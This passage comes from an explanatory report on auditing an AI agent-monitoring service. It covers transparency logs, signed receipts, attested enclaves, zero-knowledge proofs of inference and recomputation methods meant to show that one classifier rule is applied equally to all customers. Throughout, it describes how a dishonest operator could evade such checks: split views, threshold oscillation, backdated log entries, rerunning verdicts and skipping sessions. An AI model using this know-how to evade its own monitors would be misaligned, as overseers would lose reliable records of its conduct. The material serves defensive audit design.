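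A large group also creates more chances for false alarms. Twenty customers form 190 pairs. An auditor who compared every pair, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, could expect nine or ten false alarms about an honest service. Comparing each customer with the rest of the group takes only 20 tests and would produce about one false alarm. The auditor can then use new sessions to retest any customer who stands out.

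Researchers have proposed other ways to share the work. *Detecting price and search discrimination on the Internet* (2012) outlined a distributed watchdog system that shoppers could use to detect unequal prices. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), several auditors query the same language model and exchange aggregated statistics, so each can estimate the model's fairness from everyone's queries. This spreads the work and covers a wider range of queries, but the aim is to measure how a model treats different groups of people. If customers of a monitoring service only combined their totals, the average would hide B's lower flag rate.

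Real traffic can still provide useful evidence, because it shows how the service behaves outside of tests. Suppose the service flagged 30 of customer A's 1,000 sessions and 40 of customer C's 1,000 sessions, and A and C want customer B to learn only the total. A and C secretly agree on a random number, say 5,312. A adds it to its count and reports 5,342, while C subtracts it and reports −5,272. B adds the two reports and gets 70, because the random number cancels out. B can then compare its own flag rate with the combined rate of 3.5%.

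This protects A and C only if neither helps B, since B could work out C's count if A revealed its own. It also depends on both reporting honestly. If B had only 15 flags in 1,000 sessions, the cause could be the secret threshold or better-behaved agents, and the customers would need a paired test to find out which. Even equal verdicts on the same sessions would not show whether the shared rule produces more errors on one customer's kind of work than on another's.

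## Commitments and public logs of the rule in force

A paired test can show that customers A and B got different verdicts on the same sessions. To explain the difference, the auditor has to rely on the service to say which instruction and settings it was using for each, and the service could give whichever answer looks best. To make its answer believable, the service can publish in advance a short value that commits it to one version of the rule without revealing the text.

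### Committing to a rule without publishing it

Monitoring services have a reason to keep their classifiers' instructions secret, because an attacker who read them would know what to avoid. Kroll and colleagues consider the same problem in tax audits, where publishing the selection rule would help tax cheats. They propose a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope.

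In a simple version, the service joins the text of its instruction to a long random number, called the opening key, hashes the two together, and publishes the hash. When the service later reveals the text and the key, anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. The service can't swap in a different text later, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. The key is essential when the secret is short. If the service published a plain hash of B's threshold, a competitor could hash the numbers from 1 to 10 and see which one matched.

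The full protocol has four steps:

1. Before the cases arrive, the decision-maker commits to its policy and publishes the commitment somewhere that establishes the date, such as a newspaper.
2. For each case, it commits to the input and to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed policy, applied to the committed input, gives the committed decision. The proof reveals nothing else about any of them.
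4. If someone challenges a decision, a court or auditor can order the decision-maker to open the commitments, and can check the contents against the published values.

Anyone can then check that the verdicts for A, B and C all refer to the same policy commitment, without seeing the policy or the customers' traffic.

Kroll and colleagues describe a corrupt tax authority that picks its victims, guesses what their tax returns will contain, and writes a policy that selects them. The authority can't do this if it has to commit to the policy long before the returns are filed. A monitoring service can't always commit that early, because a new kind of attack may require a new instruction within hours. It could publish routine changes a week before they take effect and mark the others as emergencies, so that an auditor could see how often it made emergency changes.

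US voting machines show why the rule in use needs to be linked to the approved rule. Many jurisdictions require certified voting software, but Kroll and colleagues report that polling places have in many cases used updated, uncertified versions because of pressure for new features or bug fixes.

Without the third step, a service could commit to a meaningless file, or destroy the opening key when an auditor asked for it. The auditor would know that the service had misbehaved but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then assume the worst about the missing file, as American courts may do when a party destroys evidence.

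Zero-knowledge proofs require a lot of computation for large neural networks, but an auditor who can rerun the classifier may not need them. After the service has published its commitments, the auditor picks 300 decisions at random, has the service open the commitments for those decisions, and applies the committed policy to each input. If all 300 results match the service's verdicts, the 1% bound described earlier applies to the rate of departures from the policy.

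### Settings as committed inputs

The protocol works only if the committed input includes everything that affected the decision. For a service like Watcher, that means the transcript, the earlier human decisions in the session, the customer's settings and any random numbers.

The service can generate all its random numbers from a single starting number, called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can replay the draw. To stop the decision-maker from choosing a convenient seed, Kroll and colleagues suggest combining several values that it can't control or has already fixed, such as a number chosen by the person affected and a number the decision-maker committed to long before. A service that reviews only a sample of traffic, as Microsoft does, could draw the sample this way. It would also have to fix the order of the cases in advance, or it could rearrange them to keep particular cases out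 of the sample. A seed doesn't remove the rounding differences described earlier, so a rerun may still change the verdict on a borderline session.

The service should commit to each customer's settings separately and give each customer the key to open its own commitment. If B had asked for a threshold of 8, B could open its commitment and check that the threshold is 8. The common policy would then correctly produce fewer flags for B than for A, and A wouldn't need to learn B's settings. The service could record staged updates and experiments by also committing to the group each customer is in.

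If B had not asked for a threshold of 8, the chance of discovering it would depend on where the service had put it.

| Where the service puts B's threshold of 8 | How it could come to light |
|---|---|
| In B's committed settings | B opens the commitment and sees an 8 |
| Only in the running system, while B's committed settings give a 6 | The service can't produce a valid proof for an unflagged session that scored 6 or 7 |
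| In a line of the secret policy that applies only to B | An auditor reads the policy, or the service has to prove that the policy ignores the customer's identity |

In the last case, all three customers have the same policy commitment, B's settings look correct and every proof is valid. Kroll and colleagues point out that zero-knowledge proofs can also cover properties of the policy, for example that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if their gender were reversed. A monitoring service could similarly prove that a verdict would have been the same under another customer's name. But file paths and email addresses in a transcript often reveal whose agent it is, so the policy could single out B without using the name field. The auditor should therefore also read the policy, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

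### Merkle trees and append-only logs

A service with hundreds of customers that revises its instructions every few weeks will soon have thousands of commitments to publish. It needs a transparency log, a public record where it can add entries but can't change or remove them without being noticed. Each entry could contain commitments to the classifier's instruction and the customers' settings, a hash of the published rule, the name and version of the underlying model, and the date they take effect.

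Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which condenses any number of entries into one hash, called the root, that changes if any entry changes. With four entries, the log hashes each entry, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes the two new hashes together to produce the root.

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the service supplies the hash of the fourth entry and the combined hash of the first two. The customer hashes the third entry, combines the result with the fourth entry's hash, combines that with the hash of the first pair, and checks that the result equals the root. The supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, and each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. With 1,024 entries, the proof takes ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes, and with a million entries it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

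The customer also needs to know that the service hasn't rewritten old entries while adding new ones. Suppose the customer saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The service supplies a consistency proof, which in this case is the combined hash of entries five to eight. The customer combines this hash with the saved root and checks that the result matches the new root. If the service had altered any of the first four entries, the two wouldn't match. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but the proof for a log of 1,024 entries never needs more than 11.

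### Split views and witnesses

A dishonest service could create a split view by keeping two logs. It could show A and C a log in which the default threshold is 6, and show B one in which it is 8. Both logs would pass every inclusion and consistency proof, because each is a valid Merkle tree.

Customers can expose a service that shows them different logs by comparing roots. If customers A and B each hold a signed root for a log of 40 entries, and the roots differ, the service has signed two incompatible histories. Anyone can check the two signatures as evidence. Once the logs diverge, the service can't merge them, because no consistency proof will connect B's old root to A's new one.

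Comparing roots can expose a false log only if a customer who was shown that log takes part. If the service deceives one of 200 customers and ten of them compare roots, there is a 5% chance that the deceived customer is among the ten. Witnesses solve this problem without customers having to contact each other. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it saw, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Customers then reject any root without enough witness signatures.

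The number of signatures customers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are five witnesses and customers require three signatures. Two conflicting roots need six signatures in total, so a split view is possible if just one witness signs both. If customers require four signatures, the two roots need eight, so at least three witnesses must sign both. Requiring all five is safest against collusion, but then one offline witness can block every update.

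Witnesses don't stop the service from treating one customer differently by briefly changing the rule for everyone. It could log a threshold of 8 just before B's nightly batch of sessions and log a return to 6 an hour later. Every customer would see the same log, but B's traffic would always fall under the higher threshold. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) discusses this kind of oscillation attack and suggests that auditors check the timestamps of the log's roots against a policy on how often the operator may make updates.

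### What Certificate Transparency has caught and missed

The best-established logs of this kind record website certificates. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular site. Browsers trust many authorities, and a careless or dishonest one could issue a certificate that lets someone impersonate a bank. Under Certificate Transparency, specified most recently in RFC 9162 (2021), authorities submit their certificates to public logs. Major browsers reject certificates that lack signed promises from log operators to include them. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

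In September 2015, Google found such a certificate for google.com, issued by Symantec's subsidiary Thawte. Symantec said it came from internal testing. After further incidents, browser makers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

An unauthorized certificate can also stay in the logs for a long time without its victim noticing. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up website addresses. Cloudflare learned of them only when outsiders reported them in September 2025, and it acknowledged failures in its monitoring of the logs.

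A monitoring service's log would likewise help only if someone watched it, and watching it would be harder. Google knew which certificates it had requested, so an unfamiliar one was immediately suspicious. A customer who sees a new commitment to a secret instruction learns that the service has changed something, but not whether the change is harmful.

### Public checks on secret lists

Content scanning raises a problem closer to that of a monitoring service, since it compares people's files with a secret list. In 2021, Apple proposed that phones check photos against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Apple would use one list worldwide and add an image only if child-protection organisations in two jurisdictions had supplied it. The design was also meant to be auditable, so that Apple couldn't insert other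 content. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Apple's protocol gave users no proof that everyone had the same list.

In *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms*, Levy and Robinson (2022) propose publishing the root of a Merkle tree built from the images. A query would fail if the database didn't match the published root, and an outside auditor would inspect the images. They acknowledge legal barriers to this inspection but expect them to be fairly easy to overcome. This design would tie the published list to the list in use, which a log of commitments alone doesn't do.

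Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, developed protocols for three public checks on a secret list:

- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful item is not on the list.
- Users eventually receive notice if the system wrongly matched their content.

They describe the protocols as practical and efficient, but say technology alone can't fully resolve doubts about the list or the software that uses it.

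The first check would carry over directly to a monitoring service, since an outside group could read an instruction and sign its commitment. The second would work for an explicit list, such as storage addresses that the classifier ignores, because C could ask for proof that a given provider wasn't on it. But no such proof is available if the exemption is a sentence in an instruction that a language model has to interpret. The third addresses wrong matches, whereas C's problem after the March rewrite is missing alerts.

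Thomas and colleagues at Google come closest to the equality claim. They require that two users who check the same item during the same period get the same answer. In their design, organisations called curators identify harmful items and sign a hash of each one. An enforcer combines the hashes into an encrypted blocklist and sends it to every user's device, with a signed log root and an inclusion proof. The device hashes the list and checks that this hash is the latest entry in the log. If the device checked only that the hash was somewhere in the log, the enforcer could give some users an old list.

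To look up a file, the device disguises the file's hash with a secret number and sends it to the enforcer. The enforcer applies its own secret number and returns the result. The device then removes its disguise and looks for the resulting value in its copy of the list. The enforcer doesn't learn which file the user checked or whether it matched, and the user doesn't learn what else is on the list. If there is a match, the device decrypts the curators' signatures, which the user can show to a journalist or a court to dispute the entry.

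Thomas and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the list on the enforcer's server, for devices without enough storage. The table gives their measurements for a Pixel 6 Pro phone and a 96-core server, with one curator and excluding network delays.

| | List on the device | List on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting storage on the device for a million entries | 98 MB | None |
| Data sent and received per lookup | 64 bytes | About 103 KB |
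| Device's computing time per lookup | 0.17 ms | About 6 ms |
| Server's computing time per lookup | 0.08 ms | 1.4 seconds for about 870,000 entries |

Most of this overhead comes from hiding users' files and the contents of the list. A monitoring service already sees its customers' traffic, so it would need only the log. Checking an inclusion proof takes a few hash computations.

The design by Thomas and colleagues covers only exact copies of known items, not new harmful content, which usually requires a machine-learning classifier to detect. Its guarantee also depends on the device checking the list, or a part fetched from the server, against the log and then doing the matching itself. When a monitoring service judges sessions on its own servers, C can use an inclusion proof to check which instruction the service has announced, but not which one it used. A customer that hosts the monitoring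 software itself can hash the instructions and thresholds in its own copy and compare them with the log, but it would still have to trust the supplier of the language model.

### Receipts that the customer keeps

A log of rules also doesn't record which version the service claims to have applied to a particular session. The service can record this in a signed receipt that it gives the customer with every verdict.

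Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, designed signed receipts for the actions of AI agents. They address the problem, noted earlier, that whoever runs a system can falsify its logs. In the proposed protocol, called Sello, each outside service that an agent contacts records what it saw:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
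3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log whose roots witnesses also sign.
4. The owner later finds the receipts in the log, checks the signatures and inclusion proofs, and decrypts the contents.

A receipt is 467 bytes, however large the action was. On an Apple M2 laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. At the rate Figuera measured for batches, an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they exclude the delay of submitting receipts to a real one. Figuera reports that no services have adopted the protocol, and they currently have little incentive to.

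A monitoring service could issue similar receipts for its verdicts, including "not flagged". Each would contain the verdict, the time, a hash of the session, and the numbers of the log entries for the instruction and the customer's settings. These receipts would be weaker evidence than Figuera's in one respect, because the signer in Sello is independent of the agent whose actions it records, while the service would be signing statements about its own conduct. The signature wouldn't show that those statements were true, but it would prevent the service from later denying that it had made them, or giving a different account once it knew what the auditor was looking for.

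The customer's own records would help with another weakness of Sello. Figuera points out that an inclusion proof shows a receipt is in the log, but not that the log's operator has returned every matching receipt. An operator could return ten of 20, and all ten would pass every check. An agent can also avoid leaving receipts by not contacting any participating service. By contrast, a monitoring customer that sends 1,000 sessions knows to expect 1,000 receipts. If it gets 990, it can ask about the other ten. A service that reviews only a sample should issue receipts marked "not reviewed" for the rest.

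Putting every receipt in a public log would reveal how much traffic a service handles, and possibly how much each customer sends. The service could instead give receipts directly to customers and publish only one Merkle root a day covering all the receipts. Even with a million verdicts a day, each customer could use a 640-byte proof to check that a receipt was included.

Receipts would also strengthen the paired test. Suppose A and B submit identical sessions and get receipts with the same session hash, instruction and committed settings, but different verdicts. The service then can't attribute the difference to an update that had reached only one of them. It could still attribute a single mismatch to random variation, so the auditor would need as many pairs as before.

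### The March rewrite with a log

If the invented service had kept a witnessed log and issued receipts since January, the evidence in those records would depend on what the staff did when they rewrote the instruction.

| What the staff did in March | What an auditor could find |
|---|---|
| Logged the new instruction | A new entry dated March, which later receipts refer to |
| Logged it but gave it a January date | A January date in an entry that the log received in March |
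| Logged it but hid the entry from C | Two conflicting roots, or a root without enough witness signatures |
| Used it without logging it | No new entry, and April receipts that still refer to the January instruction |

In the first case, if the entry had a version and a date, the change would no longer be silent, because C could see that the instruction had changed even though the published rule had not. But the commitment would hide the new text, so C wouldn't know that the classifier had stopped counting uploads to large storage providers. An auditor could have the service open both commitments, then compare the two instructions. C would learn what had changed sooner if the service had to publish a short description with each entry, though C would have to trust that description until someone opened the commitments.

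The backdated entry would fail because whoever wrote it can't change when the log received it. Figuera applies the same reasoning to stolen signing keys. Someone who has stolen a key can put any date on a receipt, so Figuera uses the time the log received the receipt to decide whether it is valid. An auditor should do the same for changes to the rule.

If the staff used the new instruction without logging it, the auditor could not detect the change from the log alone. The auditor would first have to compare the February and April verdicts on the 20 test uploads described earlier. The receipts would show that the service claimed to be using the same instruction in both months. The auditor could then have the service open the January commitment and run that instruction on the 20 uploads, using the model version named in the log. If the January instruction flagged them and the April receipts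 recorded "not flagged", the service would have to explain the contradiction.

The explanation might be innocent. If the supplier had changed the model without changing its name, the service's staff could have logged everything correctly and still issued receipts for verdicts that the January system would not have given. If the change came before the auditor's rerun, the rerun might not reproduce the January verdicts. To rule this out, the auditor would need evidence of which model ran, and a commitment to the model's name doesn't provide that.

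## Proof that the stated classifier ran

A service that secretly rewrote its instruction in March could still sign receipts naming the January version. Better evidence can come from a processor that signs a statement about the program it ran, a mathematical proof of the computation, or a trusted party that repeats the computation. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research workshop, describes proving which model version is running as commercially useful and apparently feasible with current methods.

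### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. The hardware can also sign an attestation, which states which program the enclave is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use attestations to expose developers who advertise a safety filter for their AI agent but skip it or run a modified one. Their system works as follows:

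1. The developer loads a public program, which includes the filter, into an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The platform computes a hash of the program, known as the measurement.
2. The developer adds the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover.
3. When a user sends a request, the program runs the agent under the filter and hashes the request and the response together.
4. The platform signs a document that contains the measurement and this hash.
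5. The user checks the signature with the platform's public key, works out what measurement the public program should have, and hashes their own copy of the request and response. The signature must be valid and both hashes must match.

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the response shown to the user in another 100. The user's checks caught every attempt. This confirms that the hashes and signatures work as intended, but the researchers did not simulate attacks on the hardware.

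Filters and agents took 25% to 38% longer inside the enclave. A check by Llama Guard 3, a model that labels text safe or unsafe, took 547 milliseconds instead of 421 outside it. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and the user took 5 milliseconds to verify it. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, or only about $140 a month. That was 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent, mainly because an enclave has to hold the whole system in memory.

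A monitoring service could use the same design, with its customers as the users. The measured program has to be public so that customers can work out what the measurement should be. The classifier's instruction could stay secret. The program could read the instruction and the customer's settings as inputs, check them against the service's logged commitments, and include those commitments in the signed hash. If the staff had loaded a new instruction in March without logging it, the check would have failed.

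How much an attestation covers depends on where the model runs. Jin and colleagues called all their models, including Llama Guard, through other companies' APIs, so their attestations cover the program that sent the text but not the model that classified it. An attestation for Watcher would have the same gap. It could show that Apollo Research's program sent a certain transcript and instruction to the supplier's address and compared the returned score with 6, but it would look the same if the supplier had silently updated the model. To close the gap, the service would have to run an open model inside an enclave, or the supplier would have to attest its own servers.

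A service could also run a session several times and keep the verdict it prefers. If the classifier flags a borderline session on 70% of runs, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one "not flagged", and that verdict would come with a valid attestation. The program could prevent most of this by taking its random numbers from a seed the customer supplies, though rounding differences would still give the service some choice of verdict in borderline sessions.

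Customers also have to trust whoever makes or operates the hardware. Jin and colleagues rely on Amazon to measure the program correctly and protect the signing keys. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a blog post by the technology firm noze, notes that companies can use attestation today, but that the protection declared for the H100, a common AI chip, excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This exclusion matters most when the service keeps the machines in its own building, because the customer is then checking the party that has physical access to them.

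### A plan that both sides sign

In Jin and colleagues' system, the developer chooses the program and users check it afterwards. Under the protocol in *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, the monitor and the monitored party both sign a plan beforehand, and an open language model then carries it out inside an attested enclave. The plan specifies the inputs, the steps and the outputs that may leave the enclave. Any change to the scope of the monitoring needs new signatures from both parties.

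Suppose the invented service and customer C sign a plan to look for unauthorised data transfers. C encrypts its transcripts so that only the enclave can read them. The service submits its classifier's instruction. The model checks whether the instruction falls within the published monitoring policy and, if so, applies it to the transcripts. Ordinary code then filters the result and can reduce it to a single yes or no. The service gets its verdict without reading the transcripts, so it can't search them for C's prices or suppliers.

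If the plan contains the instruction word for word, the staff would have needed C's signature for the March rewrite. If the plan only requires instructions to stay within the published policy, the new instruction would probably have passed without C's signature, because it looked for less than the policy allows. The protocol mainly protects customers from excessive monitoring, but C's monitoring had covered too little.

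The protocol also doesn't guarantee that all customers have the same plan. B would at least see the threshold of 8 in its own plan, but it wouldn't know that A's plan had a threshold of 6 unless they compared plans or the service logged a hash of each. A service with hundreds of customers would struggle to collect all their signatures for an emergency change.

The proposed protocol includes an appeals process for false alarms. It is based on the assumption that if a flag is wrong, some further fact must exist that would show it, and that the flagged party has the strongest motive to produce it. That party gets a fixed time to supply more context or propose another question whose answer would clear it. For example, if the service flagged C for sending a customer list to a freight carrier, C could submit the contract that authorised the transfer. The model evaluates the appeal inside the enclave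 under signed instructions, so C can't use the appeal to smuggle out data and the service can't use it to widen the monitoring.

A dishonest party could keep submitting slightly different appeals until one succeeded. To expose this, the enclave records every appeal and its outcome in a public ledger that nobody can erase, with a few words summarising each successful one. Repeated attempts would show up as a long run of rejections, whereas an honest customer would have only an occasional quick correction. But the model is open, so a party can also practise on its own copy without leaving a record of failed attempts. Appeals wouldn't have helped C after the March rewrite either, because there was no alert to appeal against.

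### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the hardware. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of inference, in which the committed secret is the model's weights. A monitoring service would prove, roughly, that there are weights *w* that match the published commitment, and that the model with weights *w* returns the verdict *y* for the text *x*. Whoever checks the proof knows the commitment, *x* and *y*, but not *w*.

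To prove such a statement, the service first has to express the model as additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Some steps in a neural network can't be expressed this way. For those, the service uses a table of permitted input-output pairs and proves that each step's input and output match a pair in the table (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*).

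Checking a proof can take far less work than running the model, because a random test can expose a wrong answer. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. Suppose the service claims that multiplying the matrices *X* and *Y* gives *Z*. The auditor can pick a random column of numbers *r* and check whether *X*(*Yr*) = *Zr*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full product by the ordinary method. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, and the entries of *r* are random remainders, a wrong *Z* has at most a 1/*p* chance of passing.

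*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a more elaborate method called sumcheck, which also relies on random tests but lets the auditor work from a commitment instead of the weights. The service has to derive the random numbers from a hash of what it has already sent, so it can't choose convenient ones. Two different whole numbers can have the same remainder, so Solberg's system, which works with a prime of about 2.1 billion, adds checks that keep the numbers in each equation below that prime. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, or about one in 10³¹. This figure depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and counts the extra computing work that the protocol requires the prover to do.

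The best-known recent system is FlashProve, a research prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The table compares it with four others, using figures from Solberg's *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

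| System | Model | Text | Proving time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds on 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One inference | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 tokens | 14.3 hours | Infobae |
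| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 on one H100 | Solberg |

The hardware and the statements proved differ, so the ratio of two proving times doesn't measure progress. But FlashProve and VerInf used the same model, and the difference between hours and seconds is too large for test conditions alone to explain. The company Attestable reports speeds similar to FlashProve's on a smaller model, but noze found in August 2026 that outsiders could not rerun Attestable's benchmarks.

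By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the model's most likely next token. This would be a serious limitation for a chatbot, but a classifier may need only one token to answer "flagged" or "not flagged". According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), each proof is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

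Several limits would still keep a service like Watcher from using it. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and the transcript of a coding session can be far longer. Sable handles 16,384 tokens in 398 seconds, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, but anyone checking a proof needs the prompt. A monitoring service's prompt includes its secret instruction, so the service would have to either show proofs only to an auditor or extend them to cover an instruction it had committed to but not revealed. A service that rents closed models couldn't produce the proofs without its suppliers' help.

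Both systems also prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, while companies normally serve versions that use rounded decimals. In a test on Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 and the ordinary version had the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A service therefore can't keep its existing classifier and add proofs later. It has to give its verdicts with the whole-number version, and should announce the switch as a change of classifier. The switch may have little effect on accuracy. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the ordinary versions on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

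Making a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model without one. Help Net Security reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times per graphics processor for FlashProve. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If each of A's 10,000 actions in a month needed a request of that length, proving them all would cost $640, while proving a random 300 would cost about $19. A full FlashProve batch takes nearly four minutes, so a service that has to block a dangerous command would give its verdict first and supply the proof afterwards.

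Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to on-demand audits. They describe a system, IMMACULATE, that proves a random sample of a model's responses and ties the rest to a chain of hashes. A monitoring service could wait until the auditor had picked 300 past verdicts and then prove those. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result every time, so the service could produce the proofs months later if it had kept the model and the sessions.

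Weaker proofs can take much less computation. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the service commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and then reveals those along a path through the network. For Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12 milliseconds. But the service also has to reveal the weights along the path, and the check can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

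### Recomputing a sample

An auditor with the weights, the instruction and the saved sessions can run the classifier without any cryptography, but it is hard to tell an honest difference in output from a dishonest one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same request 1,000 times and always chose its most likely next token, yet produced 80 different outputs because of rounding.

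Their main method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each token is from the one that the auditor would have chosen. Many language models choose a token by scoring every candidate, adding random noise to the scores and taking the highest total. If the service and the auditor start from the same random seed, they add the same noise, and an honest service's choices will differ only because of rounding. The auditor proceeds as follows:

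1. Put the original input and the service's output through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position.
2. Add the noise from the shared seed and find the token with the highest total.
3. Subtract the total of the service's token from that of the auditor's token. The result, called the margin, is zero if they chose the same token.
4. Average the margins over many tokens, after capping extreme values, and compare the average with those from honest runs on acceptable hardware.

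The margin is (*ℓ*ₐ + *Tg*ₐ) − (*ℓ*ₛ + *Tg*ₛ), where *ℓ* is a token's score, *g* is its noise, *T* is the temperature, and the subscripts *a* and *s* mark the auditor's token and the service's. If the auditor's totals are 7.2 for "flagged" and 7.1 for "not flagged", but the service reported "not flagged", the margin is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If the totals were 9 and 4, the margin would be 5, and rounding would be a very poor explanation.

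More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the service was honest. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Differences in hardware made the smallest changes harder to detect. When honest runs of one Qwen model came from several kinds of machine, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but it could when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider. An auditor should therefore ask the service for a record of its hardware along with the seeds.

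A result based on several thousand tokens applies to the whole batch, not to any one verdict. If the classifier returns one token per session, getting even 300 tokens takes 300 sessions. The auditor would probably need more tokens than Karvonen and colleagues did, because a changed classifier would still agree with the original on most clear cases. If the classifier explains each verdict before giving it, a few sessions may supply enough tokens. Karvonen and colleagues did not test a rewritten instruction. To look for the March rewrite, the auditor would run April's sessions under the January instruction and check whether the margins exceeded the honest range.

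A second method, Activation-DiFR, detects 4-bit compression with only two tokens. The service saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal values, and the auditor compares it with one from a trusted copy. A match confirms that the service ran the model on the text, but not that the model chose the reported token. A dishonest service could run the correct classifier, save a genuine fingerprint and then report "not flagged" regardless of the scores. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining both methods where the stakes are high.

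Recomputing 300 sessions of 4,096 tokens would cost a few dollars in total, because language models cost a few dollars per million tokens to run. But the auditor has to see the weights, the instruction and the customers' traffic. If the model is closed, only its supplier can do the recomputing. The auditor also needs a copy of every model version the service has used, since a retired model may no longer be available anywhere else.

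### How the methods compare

| | Attested hardware | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer has to trust | The hardware's maker or operator, and the supplier of any model called from outside the enclave | The cryptography and the software that checks the proofs | The auditor and its copy of the classifier |
| What can stay private | The instruction and settings, if the program checks them against commitments | The weights but not the prompt, in FlashProve | Nothing from the auditor, everything from other customers |
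| Measured or estimated cost | 25% to 38% more time, plus 0.1 seconds per attestation | About 40 to 95 times the computing time | One run of the model per sampled session |
| Best suited to | Every verdict | Samples | Samples |

The software that checks proofs can also contain mistakes. FlashProve's researchers used Lean, a system for checking mathematical arguments, to prove that their protocol is sound. But Help Net Security reports that these guarantees cover a slow reference program for checking proofs, and that the fast program for everyday use has only been shown to match its results on test proofs.

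A service that runs its own model could attest every verdict and have an auditor recompute 300 randomly chosen ones. Attestation would cover the sessions that the auditor didn't choose. If someone had broken the hardware's protection and was changing more than 1% of verdicts, the sample would probably include at least one changed verdict.

### Before and after the classifier

None of these methods shows that all of a customer's traffic reached the classifier. In Watcher, most actions never reach the stronger model, so proof that this model ran correctly would not cover most decisions. A dishonest service could also skip some of B's sessions, so B would need a proof with every receipt, including receipts for sessions that the service settled at an earlier stage.

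The text that reached the classifier may not be authentic either. An attestation or proof refers to a particular text, and B can compare that text with its own copy. If the service collects the transcripts itself and B keeps no copy, B can't tell whether someone cut out incriminating lines before the classifier ran. A matching copy shows only that both parties have the same transcript, which may omit a command that the agent's software failed to record. Balan and colleagues propose linking proofs so that each stage's inputs are the previous stage's verified outputs, but in 2025 they knew of no complete system that did this.

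A proof that the classifier returned "flagged" also doesn't show that anyone acted on it. The service's staff could leave the flag in a review queue, or clear B's flags more readily than A's. The service could have the attested program send each alert straight to the customer, before any human review. This would make it harder to drop B's alerts quietly, but B would also receive the false alarms that reviewers would have removed.

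## Why a valid proof does not show that a verdict was sound

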